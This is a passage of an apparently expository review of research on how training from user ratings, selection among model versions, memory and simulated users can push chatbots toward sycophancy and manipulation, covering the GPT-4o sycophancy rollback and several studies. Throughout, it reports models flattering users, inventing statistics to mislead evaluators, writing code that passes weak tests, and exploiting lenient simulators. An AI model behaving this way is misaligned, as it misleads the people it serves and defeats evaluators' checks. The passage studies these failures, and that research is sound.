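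The researchers then had another model write several replies of its own and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more replies, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. These reward models therefore score truthful replies higher on most questions, but on a large minority they push the model towards the user's mistake.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Setting λ to ln(m₁/m₀)/k keeps agreement exactly at its original level. In the first example, λ is 1 point. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in agreement, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

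### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its account of the incident, OpenAI describes training the model by giving it prompts, rating its responses and making the higher-rated ones more likely. The company doesn't say whether any reward took later turns into account, but its explanation would hold even if none did.

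The update combined the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including some related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in weights can be enough to reverse which reply wins. Suppose the primary signal scores the cautious reply to the resignation letter 1 point above the cheerleading one, while the thumbs signal scores the cheerleading reply 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the cautious reply leads by

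(1 − w) − 3w = 1 − 4w

At a weight of 20% the cautious reply still gets the higher reward, but at 30% it gets the lower one, even though neither signal has changed. The thumbs signal may be useful on most other prompts. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it launched the model because users had responded well.

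The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI's standard measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and score better in the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

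OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, say what the primary signal was, or give any figures from the A/B test. It also didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal rather than the other changes. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

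In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that it planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. "Short-term" could describe ratings of single replies or the general habit of judging a model by its first impression. The incident is good evidence that a company can train, test and ship a harmful change while its users' ratings look favourable, but weaker evidence about how much harm thumbs-up and thumbs-down data does by itself.

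### Training on people's ratings of single replies

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a cleaner test because they started from one model and varied how it used people's preferences. Their training data came from PRISM, a 2023 project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to a range of chat models. Participants rated up to four replies to their opening message and two more at each later turn. Kirk, Liu and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs of better and worse replies to the same conversation history, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs with direct preference optimization. This training gave a reply no credit for anything that happened later in the conversation.

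The researchers trained one version on everyone's pooled ratings. Another version also learned ten vectors for each participant, which the software places before the conversation so that the model can adapt to that person's taste. The researchers compared both versions with the original model and with untuned Llama models given a written description of the user.

Two years later, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked to all four models side by side without knowing which was which. They did so on four topics: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The table shows their preferences, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

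| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating of the conversation | Would pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Untuned, with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Tuned with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

Another language model graded the replies on 1–10 scales. Those from the two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend, claiming shared experiences and encouraging an emotional bond. The grader also rated them 0.46 points more specific and slightly less opinionated.

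With length and the other traits held constant, conversation ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 1.11 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking, the two worrying traits. They were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the traits suggests that sycophancy contributed about 1.1 points to the tuned models' lead, relationship-seeking 0.7 and specificity 2.2. This split is rough because the figures are correlations, but it suggests that people didn't choose the tuned models mainly for their flattery.

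Length also explains part of the preference. The tuned models' first replies were longer, and each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 57%. Adjusting for length left the individually tuned model with a significant lead over the original but removed much of the pooled model's advantage.

Individual tuning added little to pooled tuning. It raised the rating by about 1.5 points out of 100, and the two models' rankings after a full conversation didn't differ significantly. Most of what the model learned from these ratings was therefore taste that people share, including a taste for being agreed with. (GPT-4o, playing the same participants, recovered the broad ordering of the models but predicted individual choices poorly.)

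An increase of half a point on a ten-point scale is modest, and no user in this experiment was encouraged to relapse. Participants also judged the models within an hour or so, too soon to show whether flattery harmed them. Still, the model became more sycophantic even though its training data consisted of ordinary people's ratings of single replies, with no scripted preference for bad advice.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

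Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to less accurate beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really hers, or to actions that go against her values. A transcript seldom shows all of this, so they mostly measured the potential for it. They would count a conversation in which Claude confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy, or one in which Claude writes every message she sends to her boyfriend.

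Severe cases were rare in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was higher when users were more vulnerable.

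To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for beliefs, values and actions alike. The share fell below average when users seemed to have been harmed, meaning that their messages contained signs that they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgment. These messages often expressed regret. For instance, a user who had sent a message that Claude drafted wrote "it wasn't me".

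Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception, and continued to rate their conversations more favourably than average. Unlike someone who regrets sending a text message, a user who now believes in a conspiracy doesn't realise that anything went wrong, and thinks Claude helped her discover it. She could still give a positive rating even if the company extended the rating period by weeks.

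These ratings don't show that users gave a thumbs-up because of the disempowering part of a conversation. Each rating covered a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who leave ratings aren't typical users. The same pattern did appear across subjects, so it doesn't only reflect people rating more generously when they discuss relationships than when they debug code.

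According to Anthropic's summary, users also usually asked for the kind of response they got, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back. A model can get these users' approval just by going along with them, as it can with the gameable therapy users described by Williams and colleagues.

Users seem to prefer disempowering replies, but a reward model doesn't necessarily score them higher. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected those the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strictly barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so using this reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged them much.

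### When raters can't check the answer

A person who wants the truth may still reward a wrong answer if she can't tell that it's wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Williams and colleagues cited this concurrent study as evidence from real people.

Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One version of the reward came from a model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another from a general model of chat users' preferences. In the second, the model wrote a program and earned the reward if the program passed the two easiest tests. This mimicked how people check code in a hurry.

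They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | People's error rate | Wrong answers people accepted |
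|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented statistics, picked quotations that suited their answers and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent as much time on these answers as before, so they hadn't become careless.

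For a year or so this looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Then Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, that the training software cut each story to about a tenth of its typical length. (Carroll had also worked on the experiments with gameable users.) In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

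The reward model did not have access to the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. In the reruns with the original setup, the language model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. It could hardly do better than guess, so it could only improve its argument.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with the general reward, using a newer model that reasoned before answering. When both the model and the reward model were given full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. With the shortened stories used earlier, the new model's accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the earlier drop in accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompt.

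The critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task, but only in about a third of cases, and they didn't retrain that model. Wen's team replied that a judge with limited information is a realistic part of the design. Many raters do have limited information, but most developers wouldn't deliberately hide the text a question is about from both the model and its judge.

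A narrower result still holds. If neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, training improves whatever makes an answer look true, and this can fool people who are trying to catch false answers. The size of the effect in the original study is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and it no longer gives much support to Williams and colleagues' claims about how real people respond.

### Annotators and users as targets

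Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to manipulation in deployed products, but stress that annotator feedback is "importantly different". One difference is whether the person judging a reply also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models if she did, because she will tend to favour replies that match her own view.

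Suppose that 30% of people hold some misconception. Those who hold it prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 20% of the time. If the user who states the misconception also judges the replies, agreement wins 80% of comparisons. If the judge is a stranger drawn at random, it wins

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

The Bradley-Terry formula puts the agreeing reply 1.4 points ahead when fitted to the user's own choices and 0.5 points behind when fitted to the stranger's. Using the stranger's choices removes less of the bias if people favour supportive replies even when they don't share the belief, as some earlier research suggests. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture. A direct test would have both the user and a stranger compare the same replies.

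Another difference is what the model can learn about the person who scores it. Let z be the kind of person doing the rating, P(z) the share of such people among all raters, and r_z(s, a) the score they give reply a after history s. The average score is

Σ P(z) · r_z(s, a) with a randomly assigned annotator

Σ P(z | s) · r_z(s, a) with the user herself

The history s helps to predict what kind of person the user is, but not what kind of person the annotator is.

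In the 2% example, a user described in her notes as gullible rates validation 0.9 and caution 0.4. If annotators came from the same population and rated by their own taste, their ratings would average 0.214 for validation and 0.792 for caution, regardless of the user's notes. Training would therefore favour caution even with her.

The model can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, such as trust in a confident tone or a precise statistic. The resulting fault affects every user, but it also shows up in a random sample of replies. A fault that appears only with certain users is much easier to miss, as the public tests of Williams and colleagues' models showed.

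Users also have some advantages over annotators as judges. A user who goes to a recommended restaurant will find out if it has closed, while an annotator may never learn this. Users also know what they wanted from the conversation, which annotators have to guess. Their feedback is most trustworthy when they rate a reply after seeing how things turned out and least trustworthy when they rate how it made them feel, but a thumbs-up button records both in the same way.

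Many raters fall somewhere between the two. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and judged the replies, as users do, but they were paid, and the chat models had no information about them beyond the conversation. Even the version of Llama with individual codes learned from an average of only about 45 ratings per person. Its small advantage over pooled tuning is some evidence that personal tastes are hard to learn from so little data, but a companion app can collect that many reactions from one user in a week.

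## How influence returns under single-turn training

Single-turn training gives a reply no credit for later turns, but a company developing a chatbot also compares versions, keeps the best one, collects new data from its users and trains again. These steps can favour a model for its effect on people even if that effect is not part of the gradient in any run. A reward model can also favour influence if its scores include a forecast of later turns, and memory of past chats can let a model benefit later from influence that earned no credit at the time.

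### A learner that plays against its past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learner built to be short-sighted stays that way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender alters its readers' interests and then predicts their clicks. In the paper, an incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

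Their test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the other player is the learner's own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. With γ = 0, the gradient includes only the immediate loss from cooperating, so the learner should come to defect, which counts as passing. Cooperation stands for influence here because the learner gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face next.

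A plain policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of rounds, it overwrites the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, then slightly changes every learner's settings. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Large populations with frequent copying often learned to cooperate, although each learner's own updates still used γ = 0.

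One reason is that an outer loop can cover a longer period than the gradient does. When the researchers replaced the copying with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last T rounds, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it copied learners after every round. If one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, so the software copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the original defector earns −0.5 because it defected in the previous round. Its copy earns 0.5 because it took over a game where the last move was cooperative. One round later both earn −0.5, and copies of the cooperators, who still earn 0, begin to replace them. A learner that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so its score benefits from the better conditions its earlier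 cooperation created.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the game each round, in a fixed rotation, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in a population of ten with copying every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also tested swapping in a more lifelike simulation, a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased readers' interest in similar ones, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Every recommender changes its audience under these rules, so the researchers asked whether selection made the change larger. With 20 recommenders and copying every ten steps, selection improved accuracy faster but also moved readers' interests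 faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection increased the shift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, perhaps because weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. Swapping made no clear difference to the shift. The researchers attribute this to the audiences drifting apart, so that a recommender suited to one audience may be wrong for the next.

### Keeping the version that does best

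In a company, the outer loop is the team that decides which version to release. For example, the Meta team behind the AI characters judged releases by a week of engagement, and Slingshot chose prompts by whether users returned the next day. Both measures include delayed effects, but neither shows whether a version pleased its users or changed them.

Selecting among model versions shapes behavior much less precisely than gradient training does. Choosing one version out of eight conveys at most three bits, whereas a training run can use scores for many thousands of replies. Selection over a few dozen releases is therefore unlikely to build an elaborate strategy from nothing.

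They could still strengthen a general trait, such as clinginess, if the candidates already differ in it. If results are normally distributed, the best of eight candidates scores about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. If clinginess correlates at 0.3 with the result, choosing the winner raises clinginess by about 0.4 standard deviations. Five rounds would raise it by about two standard deviations, provided each new batch varies as much as the last.

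A product test could apply the idea of context swapping by randomly assigning each user a version for every conversation, instead of one for the whole test. If one version made users dependent, their extra visits later would then be spread across all the versions. But the test would also miss good long-term effects, such as a user learning something. A simpler precaution is to choose between versions partly on ratings from people who haven't been using them.

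### Training again on people the model has changed

Some companies often retrain their models on new data from people who have been using the old model. Cursor does this every few hours. Another experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows how this can cause problems even when each reply gets credit only for its own rating.

Q-learning here estimates the value of each move by averaging the rewards that have followed it. With γ = 0 and no outer loop, 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time. This required a contrived start, with one artificial memory of a bad defection and a cooperative first state. Without that start, the learner always came to defect.

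Averaging rewards across periods can be misleading. Suppose a learner cooperates 90% of the time in one period and 10% of the time in another of equal length. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the same situation, yet the average reward over both periods is −0.18 for cooperating and −0.32 for defecting. Cooperation has the higher average because most of it happened when conditions were good.

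Thumbs-up data could mislead a reward model in the same way. If one version of a chatbot flatters its users for months, they might grow fond of it and become generous with their ratings. If the next version is more candid, its users might rate more strictly. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings would associate flattery with approval, partly because the flattered users had become more generous raters. It could correct for this only if the chat history showed how the users had changed. Asking one user to compare two replies side by side removes the problem, since the same person in the same mood judges both. The argument that this problem could arise with chatbots still rests on a toy experiment.

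Retraining can also reward a model when nobody rates its outputs. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when users publish the outputs they like and a developer trains the next model on them. They point out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web data that included text people had made with GPT-3. They prove that imitating only the outputs people kept moves the model in the same direction as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for those outputs and 0 for the rest, since a discarded output adds nothing to either update.

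To test the loop, Corrêa and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains and trained it on its own correct solutions. After five generations, it solved 196% more puzzles in two domains and 401% more in the third. A program checked the solutions in place of users, so the experiment shows that such a loop can teach a skill, but not that it teaches influence. They warn that a reward nobody wrote down is hard to control and may work against safety training.

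People's choices about which text to keep act as an unwritten reward, and its horizon depends on whether they keep whole conversations or single replies. If a user posts a whole conversation because it ended well, training the model to imitate it reinforces every reply, including the early ones that led to that ending. The early replies then get credit for the later outcome, even though the developer only trains the model to predict text. Selecting replies one at a time, without looking at what followed, would remove that credit.

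Influence can also build up without any reward for it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of people who each estimate some quantity from their own noisy observations. A language model combines their opinions and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion. The language model then learns from the updated opinions, so it counts the same evidence again.

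Let λ₁ be how much weight the language model gives to people's stated beliefs, and λ₂ how much weight they give to its answers. With N − 1 people and one model, the group settles on the truth if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ ≤ 1

and otherwise becomes confident in something false. For 100 people, setting both weights to 0.09 gives 0.81, which is safe, but 0.11 gives 1.21. The condition is less alarming for millions of users than it looks, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

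Qiu and colleagues also had 100 simulated people discuss topics from a Reddit debating forum with a simulated authority that learned from them. In one run, opinions began in two camps but fell within a narrow range after 200 rounds. In real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, although in some cases it increased over time. This evidence is suggestive, but a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for.

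Evidence from outside the feedback loop, such as fact-checking, would weaken the effect. Switching from users to annotators might not be enough, because the AI models that annotators use may influence them too, as *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes.

### Scores that include a forecast

A rater may judge a reply by where she expects it to lead. If she adds to her rating half the reward she expects at the next turn, the frightening reply in the mole example wins even under single-turn training, just as it would with γ = 0.5.

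A human rater would probably mark the reply down for frightening people for no good reason, but a prediction of how long the user will stay doesn't include that judgement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 recommended videos by how much they would add to a viewer's watch time over the whole session. That score depends on everything the viewer watches afterwards, so choosing the highest-scoring video each time is less short-sighted than it looks.

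Retraining makes such a system more far-sighted. After each deployment, the developer updates the predictions to reflect what tends to follow a recommendation under the latest system, and the next system uses them to choose. Carroll and colleagues prove that, with accurate enough predictions, this process converges to the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. (IterPO uses estimates of future reward on the same principle.) Carroll and colleagues also suggest treating a system's real horizon as the longest one in any metric it optimizes. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and extra filters may weaken the effect of retraining.

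Some products use such scores. Slingshot, for example, trained its chatbot on predictions covering several days. The case of a human rater who looks ahead is supported here only by argument. Developers can stop influence from returning this way by using only labels given before the next message and telling raters to judge the reply as it stands, but a useful clarifying question would then lose credit too.

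### When the user's preferences change

Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ(s, a), where θ stands for everything about a person that affects her ratings, including her beliefs, mood and tastes. An action a can change θ as well as the situation s. Adding up rewards over time can therefore mean adding ratings from quite different versions of the same person.

Their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows the effect of the horizon. With his ratings of −100 for the first exposure and +100 for each later one, and 0 for leaving him alone, the totals are:

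| Steps counted | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

A system that counts only one step's reward leaves Bob alone unless he is already a believer. If he is, it shows him more because doing so earns 100. In this example, he would have returned to his original views if the system had stopped.

Suppose something other than the recommender, perhaps a friend, has a 1% chance of converting Bob each day. With no recommender, he recovers the next day, so about 1% of people like him are believers at any time. With the one-step system, nobody recovers, and after 100 days 63% are believers. The system converted none of them and had no incentive to. Asking Bob again what he wants wouldn't help, because once converted he would ask for more.

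Longer horizons can correct some of the harm that short ones cause, and YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait. But there may be no safe length. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, influencing a user loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, then 8, and one point less each step after that. Leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influence scores higher in total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and lower for all others.

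Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to measure the harm from short-sighted systems. Their simulated users gradually adapted their tastes to what they expected to see, and were easier to predict with some tastes than with others. The researchers scored each recommender by how much users engaged with its choices, and by how well those choices suited the users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

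| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with starting tastes | Fit with tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender shifted nearly everyone towards one set of tastes. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree, although it was not rewarded for future engagement. The penalized versions also had to choose items that suited the other two sets of tastes, which kept users' tastes closer to what they would otherwise have been. For the long-horizon system, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%.

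This is experimental evidence that a system can shift preferences without an incentive to, but it comes only from simulated users in a setting the researchers designed to reward manipulation. The penalty also requires a good model of how people would have changed on their own. For a chatbot, that change is hard to define, since a user may have come to have her mind changed.

### Memory of earlier chats

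The one-step system keeps Bob a believer only if it can detect that he has become one. A chatbot with memory may have this information in its prompt. Suppose a user comes to rely on a chatbot for every decision, and the software stores this fact in her profile. Single-turn training doesn't reward the model for making her dependent, but it does reinforce whatever replies dependent users rate highly. With the profile in its prompt, the model can give her those replies without first asking a question that reveals her dependence.

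The best evidence for this route is Williams and colleagues' one-reply therapy experiment, in which notes about each user worked like a stored profile. Because those notes were fixed in advance, the experiment shows that a model can exploit a profile, but not that the profile would come to record the model's own influence. Evidence from products is weaker, and includes OpenAI's cautious remarks about memory and sycophancy in GPT-4o.

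A developer could leave profiles out of the training prompts, so that the model can't learn which replies win approval from which kind of user. The developer would then have to teach useful personalization in some other way, and a model given profiles only after training might still use them to flatter. The developer could instead keep the profiles but have annotators score the replies, since an annotator's approval doesn't depend on how attached the user has become.

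## Simulated users and real people

Williams and colleagues' experiments used simulated users, as did most of the multi-turn training described so far. A simulated user models both the probability of each message a person might write next, P(uₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and how that person would judge the reply. An error in either can make manipulation look easier or harder to learn than it would be with real people.

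### The same experiment with GPT-4o

Kirk and colleagues, who found that people preferred Llama models tuned on human ratings, repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The prompt gave GPT-4o the participant's demographic details and her own description of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the conversations that she had held with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same topics before ranking them. The comparison covers 1,855 rankings from 497 people:

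| | GPT-4o read her conversations | GPT-4o held its own | Her own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Agreement with her ranking (1 = identical, 0 = chance) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite model (chance = 25%) | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The last column compares each person's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings, since people aren't perfectly consistent either. The correlations in the first row are high but rest on only four models, and when GPT-4o read people's conversations, it put the top two models in the wrong order.

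A simulator like this may be good enough for choosing between models on average, but it is a poor guide to targeting, which depends on differences between individuals. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. Such a simulation will probably understate how much a model can gain by treating users differently, unless the experimenters write a vulnerable minority into the instructions, as Williams and colleagues did.

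Simulated users also rewarded slightly different traits than people did. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale raised a model's odds of being ranked first. The increase was 18% with people and about 32% with simulated users who held their own conversations. Acting like a friend raised the odds by 12% with people but didn't help with simulated users. Simulation therefore somewhat exaggerates the reward for flattery and misses the reward for emotional closeness, which matters most on companion apps.

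GPT-4o also favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People ranked the first model best 24% of the time and the last one 29% of the time.

### Flattery from turn to turn

Real users rarely flatter a chatbot. When a language model graded users' messages for sycophancy from 1 to 10, real users averaged 1.18, with 90% of their conversations getting the lowest score, while simulated users averaged 3.41. The chatbots were more sycophantic than the real users they talked to, but less sycophantic than the simulated ones.

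Kirk and colleagues then examined whether flattery on one side predicts more of it on the other. They used conversations between the two tuned models and 486 participants in which the user wrote at least three messages. This gave 6,784 observations of turns with people and 6,767 with their simulated counterparts. The table shows how much the second score changes for each extra point in the first, after allowing for the same party's previous score:

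| Extra point of sycophancy in… | Change in… | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's previous reply | the user's next message | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| the user's message | the model's reply to it | +0.151 | −0.084 |

In conversations between a model and a real person, flattery from either side predicts slightly more flattery from the other, whereas with simulated users, the model becomes less flattering as the user becomes more so. Multi-turn experiments with simulated users would therefore understate sycophancy, because they lack this mutual reinforcement.

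The missing effect is small, however. An extra point in one model reply predicts 0.057 × 0.151, or about 0.009 points, in the next reply through the user's response. The model's own consistency from one reply to the next contributes 0.39 points. By these figures, a one-point increase in flattery shrinks to about 0.4 after one turn and 0.16 after two, so they give no sign that flattery keeps growing. The coefficients are also only associations, and a subject that invites warmth could raise both scores.

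Tests of sycophancy often use simulated users too. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes five messages in each of 500 scenarios, following a plan for putting pressure on the chatbot. The test measures how a chatbot handles that kind of pressure, but not how often real users apply it.

### How training exploits a simulator

Simulated users are usually chat models instructed to act like a person, and they still behave like chat models in many ways. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Rewriting the prompt changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated users from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

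*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but 77.8% of the time with some simulators. The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering everything it needed, cooperating when it made mistakes and never becoming truly frustrated.

Training a model with a lenient simulator can teach it bad behaviour. Suppose a model can either return a flawed edit at once or first ask a question that leads to a good edit. People accept the flawed edit 30% of the time and the good one 80% of the time. A lenient simulator accepts the flawed edit 90% of the time and the good one 85% of the time, because it slightly penalises the question. Training on the simulator's approval then favours the flawed edit. As with errors in a reward model, training tends to push the model towards the behaviour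 that the simulator overrates most.

The direction of this bias for manipulation depends on the simulator. A simulator that treats every lie as true will overstate the reward for lying. If it instead rates nearly every reply highly, the model has little incentive to manipulate, because honest replies already score well.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how misleading a simulator can be. Let H be the number of turns, R_max the largest possible reward at one turn, and δᵢ the average difference between the simulated and real probabilities of the user's next message at turn i, counting from 0. For any fixed policy,

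|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · [ Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_H₋₁ ]

Early errors get more weight because they change the rest of the conversation. If δ is the same at every turn, the bracket equals δH(H + 1)/2, which is 3δ for two turns and 55δ for ten. This is a worst case, and the real gap may be far smaller. But δ can also grow during training, as the policy moves towards conversations that the simulator handles badly. Simulated evidence about manipulation is therefore weaker over ten turns than over one or two, even with the same simulator.

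Wang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. For the editing task, the score measures how closely the final document matches a target text:

| Training | Maths accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| On fixed conversation histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| With a prompted simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| With a calibrated simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Training with the prompted simulator made the model worse at editing than no training. The researchers found that such simulators accept wrong answers and give away the correct one too early, and that policies learn to exploit this. Calibrating the simulator by training it to imitate recorded user messages removed the damage to editing. The calibrated simulator also gave better maths results than the prompted one, but the gain was within the variation between runs.

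Wang and colleagues describe the calibration data as human, but the conversations came from a larger language model playing the user. The researchers also didn't test the trained models on people. The experiment is good evidence that a poor simulator can spoil training, but it doesn't show that calibration makes a simulator behave more like people.

### Simulators that learn from people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did use human data in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, which appeared the same month. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with multi-turn reward, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages people had written to ChatGPT, taken from WildChat. Conversations lasted up to five turns,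 and two judge models scored each one as a whole.

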